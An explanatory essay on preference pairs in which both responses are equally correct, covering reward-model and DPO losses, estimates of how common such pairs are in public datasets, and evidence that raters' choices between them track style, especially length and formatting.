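# Preference comparisons between equally correct responses and the weight they give to style

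## What does a comparison between two correct answers ask of a rater?

Developers often train language models on judgements of quality. A rater, either a person or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make a preference pair. Developers can use a large set of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, or to train the language model directly. For many prompts, the better response is a matter of taste. Other prompts, such as those in arithmetic or programming, have checkable answers, and the rater has to pick one response even when both are correct.

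Take a word problem from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a paper on the reasoning behind students' errors. A saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of the remainder at the last. She has five left. How many did she start with? The answer is 18. Suppose that one response to this problem is a single line:

> 5 × 2 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12, 12 × 3/2 = 18.

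Suppose the other response does the same three calculations, but with a heading for each house, a full sentence for each step and the final 18 in bold. The rater marks this longer response as better.

That label carries no information about correctness, because both solutions reach 18. A rater who cared only about correctness would have no reason to prefer either one and might as well choose at random. If 70 raters in 100 picked the long solution, something other than correctness would have to explain the 20 above an even split. Those raters may have liked the layout, found the sentences easier to follow, or wrongly believed that the terse solution had skipped something.

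### How a comparison becomes a score

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training models after pretraining, describes several ways of collecting comparisons. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Before training, almost everyone reduces these grades to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", which usually discards the strength of the preference.

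Raters also don't always repeat their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much" better, and 58.6% (17 of 29 cases) where they had called it "slightly" better. The samples are small, and the responses differed in how they used remembered facts about a user, which is quite different from comparing answers to arithmetic problems. Still, 58.6% is only a little above the 50% expected by chance, which makes slight preferences a weak basis for training.

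Some developers remove the rater's overall impression from the process. In mathematics, they can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as chosen. For questions that the supplied context can answer, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a rule that compares two responses on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness to the context, then on correctness, then on completeness. The first difference decides the label, and pairs with no difference are discarded. Under such a rule, the two vacuum-cleaner solutions would probably never reach the training set.

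A reward model is usually a language model with one extra output. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, that output turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. To fit the number to comparisons, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, responses $A$ and $B$, and a score $r$, it sets

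$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the chance that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. With equal scores the chance is one half. With a reward gap (the difference between the two scores) of 1 it is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for scores that make the observed labels as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

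$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

on average over the data, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss on a pair is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step therefore widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the push is strongest where the current ranking disagrees with the label.

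A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* by showing that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score therefore doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale. A reward model could score both vacuum-cleaner solutions near the top of its range or both near the bottom, and with the same gap between them, the loss on that pair would be identical.

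The formula also doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing a response. Its inputs are a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the loss has the same form whether a rater prefers a right solution to a wrong one or a right solution with headings to a right solution without them. How much the headings end up counting depends on the rest of the data.

The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and which does without a separate reward model. The derivation, in Zhao's presentation, starts from the usual way of putting a reward model to work. Developers adjust the language model, or policy, so that its responses earn high scores, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. A number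 $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The policy that does best under this trade-off has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, leaves

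$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by a change in log-probability. Its gradient favours a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. For the vacuum-cleaner pair, this means favouring a lower probability for a correct solution.

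### Which pairs are in question

An equal-correctness pair is a preference pair whose responses are both correct or both incorrect by the standard in use. If both are correct, it is a both-correct pair. A mixed pair has one correct and one incorrect response. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* includes a solution to the vacuum-cleaner problem that works back to 18, rejects that answer without explanation, and ends on 36. That solution and the one-line solution form a mixed pair.

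*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one set of 3,500 mathematics problems to build all four combinations: correct chosen over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The last is a mixed pair like the first, but with the wrong response labelled as preferred.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests reward models on 32 responses per prompt, all from the same language model. A verifier (a program such as an answer matcher or a set of unit tests) sorts the responses into correct and incorrect. The paper assumes that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That seems fair, and it settles the proper label for every mixed pair, where one answer is correct and the other isn't, but it gives no guidance when both are correct or both are incorrect. Raters may not label two correct answers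 a tie, because a tie means that neither response is better overall, and a rater can easily find one better.

### Style, method and what an answer check misses

When two answers are both correct, a rater can still choose between them on style and method. Style is the features of presentation that leave the content unchanged, namely length, headings, lists, tone and emojis. The two vacuum-cleaner solutions differ almost only in style. Method is how a response reaches its answer. A third solution might use $n$ for the starting number, set up $(2n/3 - 2)/2 = 5$ and solve for $n$. It could be as terse as the one-line solution and still suit a different reader, such as a pupil who has just started learning equations.

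Mathematicians who grade proofs already separate method from correctness. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated grading for university-level proofs, instructed its 48 experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different valid path from the reference solution. Presentation still affected the score, since the scale gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to a proof with only an oversight in exposition, compared with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure.

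Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured differences among correct solutions to 382 competition problems. To measure conciseness, they had a strong model shorten each solution as far as it could without changing the logic, then divided the original word count by the shortened one. Because the argument stays the same, this comes close to a pure measure of style. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Two of the paper's other measures concern method: how far a solution avoids heavy calculation, and how easy its ideas are to follow. For all three measures, Petrov and colleagues decline to say whether a high or low score is better. An expert may want a compressed argument and a novice a spelled-out one, and a laborious calculation is often more rigorous than an elegant shortcut.

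The study compared two solutions only when both were correct, then lifted this restriction to check whether it mattered. Without it, the five most accurate models lost rating in 18 of 20 cases, while the less accurate ones mostly gained. Wrong solutions can be very short and simple, so a measure of how raters feel about brevity will partly reflect errors unless correctness is held fixed.

A verifier that matches final answers passes any response ending in the right number, and some of those responses are bad in ways that have nothing to do with style or method. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogued how a small model reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Their simplest illustration is the fraction 16/64, where striking out both sixes happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. Other solutions checked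 a few cases and announced a general rule, divided by a quantity without asking whether it could be zero, or stated the right expression without deriving it. Larger models did this too. On a set of 32 questions, flawed reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose those questions because their small model only ever got them right by faulty means, so the rates are no guide to ordinary problems, and both models date from 2025.

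A response can also leave out the reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a competition problem that a Llama model answered correctly with no intermediate calculation. To guard against this, Petrov and colleagues also check whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. Outside mathematics, a response may leave out a caveat instead. In Zhao's example, the shorter of two answers to a medical question omits a critical warning, and the rater picks the longer one.

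Completeness, sound steps and necessary caveats are matters of substance. A rater who prefers a response for these reasons has noticed something the answer matcher missed, so the choice shouldn't be counted as a preference for style. Two responses can both be correct when judged by their final answers, even if only one is correct when judged by its whole argument. Anyone making a claim about equally correct pairs therefore has to say which standard they used.

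Style and substance are hard to separate in practice, and length is the hardest case. When Petrov and colleagues asked models to write more briefly, median accuracy fell by 5.5 points under a mild instruction and 10.9 under a strong one, because the models began to skip steps that the argument needed. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which studies how experts assess legal work, reports a similar difficulty with raters' preferences. Under one assumption, about 66% of the preference advantage above chance was associated with length, but the paper does not call this a bias, since a better legal answer may have to be longer to cover the edge cases. In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator compares two answers to a question about the capital of France. One is "Paris", and the other adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer,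 but it also makes two more claims, and the preference is a good one only if both are true and wanted.

### Where the question is sharp

The question is clearest where a program or an answer key can settle correctness, because anyone can then sort the pairs by type and see how raters judged each type. It becomes gradually less clear in other cases. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts such as one that asks for a colour of the rainbow. Seven answers are right and countless others are wrong. "Red" and "green" are equally correct but differ in content, so a preference between them is arbitrary rather than a matter of style or method as defined here. Malik and colleagues want a reward model to keep such preferences small while scoring every right answer above every wrong one.

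Prompts with several good answers seem to be harder for reward models. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), three annotators sorted 150 pairs by whether the prompt allowed one correct answer or several, and the reward model's predictions matched human preferences significantly less well when there were several. This result comes from one fairly small model and a modest sample.

Some prompts have no right answer. Lambert, for example, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. "Both correct" has no clear meaning there, and a preference for a certain tone or rhythm may be exactly what the developer hoped to collect, so it would be odd to call it a contaminant. Style is a concern only when the score was supposed to measure something else.

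Three questions about pairs of equally correct answers need settling. The first is how common these pairs are in the data developers actually use, since a handful among thousands of mixed pairs could do little harm. The second is how they affect training, given that the loss has no input for the rater's reason. The third is whether the resulting rewards favour style and method, and whether they ever do so strongly enough for a well-presented wrong answer to outscore a plain right one.

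## How often do both responses in a pair have the same correctness?

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt correctly with probability $p$, and a developer samples two responses independently. Both are correct with probability $p^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the chance of an equal-correctness pair is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p).$$

The term $2p(1-p)$ is the chance of a mixed pair, in which either the first response is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. It peaks at one half, when $p = 0.5$. The expected share of equal-correctness pairs is therefore at least one half, whatever the model's accuracy.

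| Chance that a response is correct | Both correct | Both wrong | Equal correctness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.905 | 0.095 |

As a model improves on a fixed set of prompts, the both-correct share rises with the square of its accuracy and the both-wrong share falls towards zero. Half of the equal-correctness pairs consist of two wrong answers at 50% accuracy, but only one in 82 does at 90%. Developers can lower the both-correct share by switching to harder prompts, because it depends on how hard the prompts are for the model that answers them.

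Real prompts also differ in difficulty. If $p$ varies from prompt to prompt, the expected share is the average over prompts:

$$1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

Putting a model's average benchmark score straight into the formula tends to underestimate the share of equal-correctness pairs, because accuracy varies between prompts. If half the prompts in a set have $p = 0.95$ and the other half have $p = 0.45$, average accuracy is 0.7. The share is 90.5% for the easy prompts and 50.5% for the hard ones, which averages to 70.5%. If every prompt had $p = 0.7$, it would be only 58%. The spread adds twice the variance of $p$ to the share calculated from average accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 70% of the prompts and never solves the rest produces no pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

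The share of pairs with the same correctness can fall below one half when the two responses come from different models. If one response is correct with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the share is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. For a strong model at 0.9 and a weak one at 0.3, this is 0.34. The share is below one half only if one model is usually right on the prompt and the other is usually wrong.

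### A count from legal questions

These are shares of the pairs a developer could form, before anyone labels or filters them. The most detailed count of what happens to pairs during labeling and filtering comes from a dataset on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, four models answered 100 expert-written questions, each with six different sets of retrieved passages, three of which included the passage that supports the answer. This produced 2,400 responses. Pairing each response with every other response to the same question and passages gave 3,600 comparisons.

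A judge model labelled the responses, and the researchers used the rule to compare them on answer behaviour, faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. This produced a preference in only 1,220 comparisons, and the researchers discarded the other 2,380 (66%) as ties.

That 66% is not the share of equally correct pairs. Where the supporting passage was missing, the rule considered only whether each response abstained, so two unsupported answers tied whatever they claimed. Comparisons without a passage make up half the total and account for 1,453 of the ties. Where the passage was present, 927 of 1,800 comparisons tied. Of the remaining 873, an attempted answer beat a failure to answer in 610, faithfulness decided 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

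The paper gives no separate figure for equal correctness, but its counts are enough to bound one. With the supporting passage present, about 914 of 1,200 responses attempted an answer. Each was in three comparisons, for a total of 2,742 appearances. In 610 of those, the other response didn't attempt an answer. The remaining 2,132 appearances form 1,066 pairs in which both responses attempted an answer.

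Correctness decided the preference in 56 pairs, so the responses in those pairs differed in correctness. In another 169 pairs, a difference in faithfulness decided the preference first, so correctness may or may not have differed. The remaining 841 pairs had matching correctness labels. Therefore, when both models answered, between 79% and 95% of the pairs had equal correctness.

The formula gives roughly that range for a fairly accurate group of models. The researchers put chance agreement on correctness labels at 74.7%. This is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ for two labels picked at random from all attempted answers, which implies that about 85% of those answers were correct. Two answers to the same question should match more often than two random answers, because some questions are harder than others. Part of the difference may also arise because the 74.7% includes answers that models attempted without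 the supporting passage.

The correctness labels seem fairly stable. When three more models judged the same responses, two judges agreed on correctness 94.2% of the time on average. However, the study covered only 100 questions in one field of law, and no legal expert checked the labels.

The rule also affects which pairs a reward model is trained on. In 957 of the 1,220 remaining pairs, the preference depended on whether to answer at all, and in fewer than 5% it depended on correctness. Without a tie option, a rater would have had to pick a winner in all 2,380 discarded comparisons.

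### What human grades imply

Two public NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, almost allow the same count for human raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response for correctness and other qualities, then compared the two. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or call neither valid. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to make annotators look harder at small differences.

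The guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. An annotator was supposed to choose "slightly better" only if there was "no difference in Instruction Following or Correctness". In the example for this grade, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the annotator prefers one for its style, formatting and some additional facts.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. The rounded average was "slightly better" for 33.3% of pairs and zero for another 22%, although the scale had no zero. They had removed pairs whose three grades were more than two points apart, so a zero could arise only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response deserved it. If annotators followed the guidelines, these pairs also had no difference in correctness. The two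 groups make up about 55% of the dataset.

That 55% is inferred from the grades and could be too high or too low. Some annotators probably chose "slightly better" when one response contained a small error, despite the guidelines. The guidelines also called for "better" if both responses were correct but one was clearer, and "much better" if they differed greatly in readability, so some equally correct pairs belonged in the higher grades. The researchers left the zero-average pairs out of training. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the 7,118 remaining pairs, so equally correct pairs are probably common in the training data too.

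In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale on 40,476 pairs, with responses to each prompt from two different models. Grades for general, scientific and coding prompts were most often near "better" for one response or the other, while grades for multilingual prompts were most often near zero. The researchers suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between models. They also note that a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and that the company behind the other three groups may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. If so, the number of slight preferences depends partly on the annotators' training, which makes it a poor measure of how many pairs are equally correct.

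A direct count would avoid this problem, because annotators for both datasets scored the correctness of each response separately. No count of pairs with equal correctness scores appears to have been published, but anyone could make one for HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA has released its scores and preferences. The nearest published figure is that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, so this figure doesn't show how many pairs were equally correct.

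There also seems to be no published audit of how often both responses to a mathematics or coding prompt in public preference sets are correct. This gap is more surprising, since an answer key or unit tests could often show which responses are correct.

The option to call neither response valid also changes the mix, because it removes some pairs in which both are wrong. The guidelines give the example of a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, to which one response wrongly answers 8 pm and the other wrongly answers 10 pm. For HelpSteer3, a single annotator's "neither" was enough to remove the pair. Among the remaining equally correct pairs, the share with two correct answers should therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

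### Open-ended votes and ties

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collects votes without a grading rubric. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation or press "tie" or "both are bad". The vote records a preference, and visitors never have to state whether either response was correct.

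*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of votes were draws in three datasets released from the platform. The share of equally correct pairs may be different, because visitors can prefer one of two correct answers. They can also record a draw when only one response is correct, such as when they miss an error in one of two proofs, or when correctness has no clear meaning, such as when they like two poems equally.

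Equal correctness probably still explains some of the draws. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models are most likely to be right.

The rate of draws barely depended on how close the two models were in overall rating, because easy prompts do more to produce two correct answers than evenly matched models do. Two evenly matched models that are each right half the time have equal correctness in only half of their pairs. If one model is right 95% of the time and the other 85%, about 82% of their pairs have equal correctness.

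Dropping the draws doesn't remove the equally correct pairs either. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses several sets of human preferences and keeps only the comparisons with an explicit winner. One set comes from Copilot Arena, an extension that shows programmers two ways of completing their code. From this set, the paper keeps only cases where the programmer accepted the second suggestion, since someone who accepts the first may never have looked at the other. This makes it more likely that the programmer compared the two. But the filter doesn't test whether either completion works, so a pair in which both work still enters the data whenever the programmer picks the second.

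### Labels from a model judge

A model judge can turn even more of these pairs into preferences, because it may rarely call a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) had GPT-4.1 compare two responses to a user's prompt. The model called ties in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons, including ties between two poor responses. Human voters in the three datasets above called ties seven to nine times as often, though the samples differ. The judge picked the opposite winner from the human voter in 1,102 cases, compared with 817 for a method that scored responses on the facts they contained. The paper attributes the judge's higher number to how rarely it called ties.

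Other model-labelled datasets start with separate scores, which developers later convert into preferences. UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, has GPT-4 scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. According to Wang and colleagues, developers averaged the four scores, labelled the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. If the two responses have the same truthfulness score, the other three scores decide the label.

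The legal dataset also used a model judge, but two thirds of its comparisons were discarded because the judge labeled each response on a few coarse scales, which often gives two responses identical labels. A judge that must name the better response will nearly always name one.

### Pairs built with a verifier

Developers who use a verifier to build pairs can exclude every pair whose responses are equally correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes a benchmark built this way. The researchers first dropped every prompt that a model had answered correctly all 32 times or not at all, because a reward model can't pick the more correct response when all of them are equally correct. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct. For the pairwise test, they then sampled five pairs from each remaining prompt, each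 with one correct response and one incorrect response.

The effect is large on easier prompts. Suppose 28 of the 32 responses are correct. The 32 responses can form 496 pairs, of which 378 are both-correct, 6 are both-wrong and 112 are mixed. The benchmark draws its five pairs from the 112 mixed pairs and excludes the other 77%.

Other datasets also pair correct responses with incorrect ones, but construct the pairs differently. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) paired correct and incorrect samples of code for the same function, using only code written by models so that a preference model couldn't succeed merely by telling human code from machine code. One of the training sets in *RM-R1* (2025) consists of 8,000 coding pairs made by prompting a model to put bugs into working code. Each pair contains a working version and a broken one, so no pair should have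 two correct responses.

Labels can still track style when only mixed pairs are kept. Wang and colleagues note that in RewardBench, an older test for reward models, the preferred mathematics solutions put their answers in a box, while the rejected ones put them after the marker "# Answer". A reward model could rank those pairs correctly from layout alone. *RM-R1* describes a similar flaw in a public training set of 80,000 pairs. In about 30% of the set, mostly mathematics and code, the chosen responses typically had one turn and the rejected ones had several. The researchers removed that portion before training.

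Researchers can also use a verifier to collect only pairs in which both responses are correct. For *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), researchers took 50 questions from a mathematics benchmark and 50 from LiveBench, a broader test. They sampled ten responses to each question from Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a high temperature to make the responses more varied, and discarded the wrong ones. They then paired a correct response that went straight to the answer with another that backtracked along the way.

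## What decides the choice when correctness is equal?

If raters chose at random between two correct answers, long and short answers would win about equally often over many pairs. Psychologists tested whether people choose at random decades before anyone collected preferences for language models, and most people didn't.

### Choosing between equally good options

In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic (1974) showed 41 students two baseball players, one with a better batting average and the other with more home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and each student filled it in to make the players equally valuable to their teams. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked the same two players alongside two others. If they had chosen at random, about ten would have ranked the player with the better batting average above the home-run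 hitter both times, and about ten would have done the reverse. Instead, 22 ranked the player with the better batting average higher both times, and 6 ranked the home-run hitter higher both times. In a pilot survey, 12 of 14 people had said batting average was more important than home runs.

A second experiment used 101 students and ten kinds of pair, including gift packages, college applicants and car tyres. The students also rated how much each attribute mattered. In 78% of choices, they picked the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important, ranging from 64% for athletes to 88% for gift packages. A week later, 80% made the same choice again.

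The students may have filled in the missing numbers badly, leaving the options unequal. To rule this out, Slovic told 11 office staff to assume that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed. Ten of them picked the neater typist. Slovic argued that people settle a hard choice with a reason they can easily defend, such as one option being better on what matters most.

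*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) developed this into the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the result to judgements of how strongly people prefer an option, and finds that the effect on rating scales is between those for choosing and matching. If this holds for language models, a forced choice and a grade such as "much better" should both overweight the more important attribute, and separate scores for each response should do so less.

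A lexicographic rule is the extreme case: it compares two options on the first attribute and uses the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The rule used to label the legal dataset works this way, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines come close.

Suppose a rater adds up all the qualities of a response, with correctness worth 5 points and headings worth 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rater chooses a correct answer with headings over the same answer without them about 52% of the time. A lexicographic rater who considers correctness first and layout second chooses the one with headings every time. Both raters almost always choose the correct answer when the other is incorrect, so such pairs would barely distinguish them.

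Slovic's results apply only partly to response pairs. His pairs were equal in overall value but differed on the most important attribute. When both responses are correct, correctness is usually the most important attribute, but it is tied, so people can't use it to choose. They probably still look for a reason rather than flip a coin, and many probably find the same reason again a week later. His experiments can't show which attribute matters most after correctness.

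Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had taken one common test, and each had also taken a test the other hadn't. Participants gave more weight to the common test, even after a warning not to overweight it. Length is like the common test in that every response has one, and raters can compare two lengths at a glance. They will find it harder to compare the directness of an arithmetic solution with the generality of an algebraic one. Length and layout may therefore gain weight partly because they are easy to compare, although predicting grades is very different from judging solutions.

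### What votes on language models show

The usual way to estimate the pull of style on real votes comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena. The site's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model, rather than each response, has a strength $\beta$. Style control adds the differences in style between the two responses:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}.$$

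Here $f_k$ is a count, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or headers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens much larger than the difference between 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale and fitted the models' strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together. If longer answers win more often than their models' strengths predict, the coefficient for length is positive.

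The coefficient for length in LMSYS's regression was 0.249, which means that between two models of equal strength, an answer one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. A difference of one standard deviation in lists raises the win rate from 50% to less than 51%. But long answers also tend to contain more lists, and when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

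In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the analysis. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each chatbot's responses into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, all small compared with the coefficient for length. The coefficient for emojis was near zero. In the raw votes, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect the latter result comes from requests such as "Roast me", where an insulting tone is part of what the user asked for.

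Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the four-feature version to new votes. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model, asked visitors to compare the models blind, then let the agents retrain their models and held a second round of voting. The ratings are based on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second.

| Coefficient | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
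|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The coefficient for length is positive every time, though in the small first round its interval just includes zero. The formatting coefficients are much less stable, and bold text goes from a clear effect to none within one study. In the raw counts from the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

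Two other platforms found similar preferences with different measures. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users compared two responses in the middle of their own conversations. Responses 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI also adjusted for loading time, because users preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. For example, slower models may have given better answers.

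In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes from *Compar:IA*, an arena run by the French government, using measures of formatting, length and language. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and answers one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. The largest positive figure, 16.8%, was for variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50. Lists had no clear effect of their own. These figures use raw differences instead of relative ones, so they can't go in the table.

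None of these regressions isolates pairs with equal correctness, because they pool votes without recording whether either response was right. The strength $\beta$ accounts for how often a model is right on average, but not for whether it was right in a particular comparison. If a model's longer answers are also more often correct, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of correctness and overstates the effect of style.

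Pooling votes can also understate the effect of style when correctness is equal. Suppose half of all votes compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, the correct answer always wins, and it is the better-formatted one half the time. In the other half of votes, correctness is equal and the better-formatted answer wins 70% of the time. Over all votes, it wins only 60% of the time. The coefficients therefore show that longer and more formatted answers tend to win, but the effect could be larger or smaller when both answers are correct. Restricting the French data to its 1,472 votes on mathematical prompts doesn't settle this either, because the estimate for bold text is positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

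### Errors that raters miss

The responses in a both-correct pair are tied on correctness, but those in a mixed pair can also seem tied if the rater misses an error. This perceived equality leads raters to decide some mixed pairs on style.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often raters fail to pick the accurate answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each prompt and then planted errors in one of them. Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. The annotators called a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose an answer, they picked the one without planted errors 76.83% of the time. Out of 100 comparisons, that is about 63 correct choices, 19 wrong ones and 18 ties.

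Some of the 63 correct choices must have been lucky. If annotators always rejected an answer when they noticed an error in it, and otherwise chose either answer with equal chance, they noticed the error in about 54% of the comparisons they decided, or 44% of all comparisons if ties count as misses. Equal chances are a reasonable assumption here because the same model wrote both answers, so their styles should be similar. In ordinary data, the wrong answer may be longer or better formatted, and annotators who miss the error could then systematically favour it.

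Findeis and colleagues suspect that annotators fall back on writing style when they miss a false statement, but they didn't test this. They also cite earlier research in which an answer's assertiveness skewed how many errors annotators perceived in it. If both effects are real, style helps make two answers seem equally correct and also helps decide which one annotators prefer.

An older experiment, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The raters may have noticed the factual errors and given them less weight, or they may have missed them. When raters judged several qualities separately, the language models judged factual accuracy much better, but the crowd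 workers' evaluations did not improve significantly. A separate question about accuracy should have helped if the crowd workers had noticed the errors but given them little weight, so it seems more likely that they missed them. The short answers may also have lost marks for missing content.

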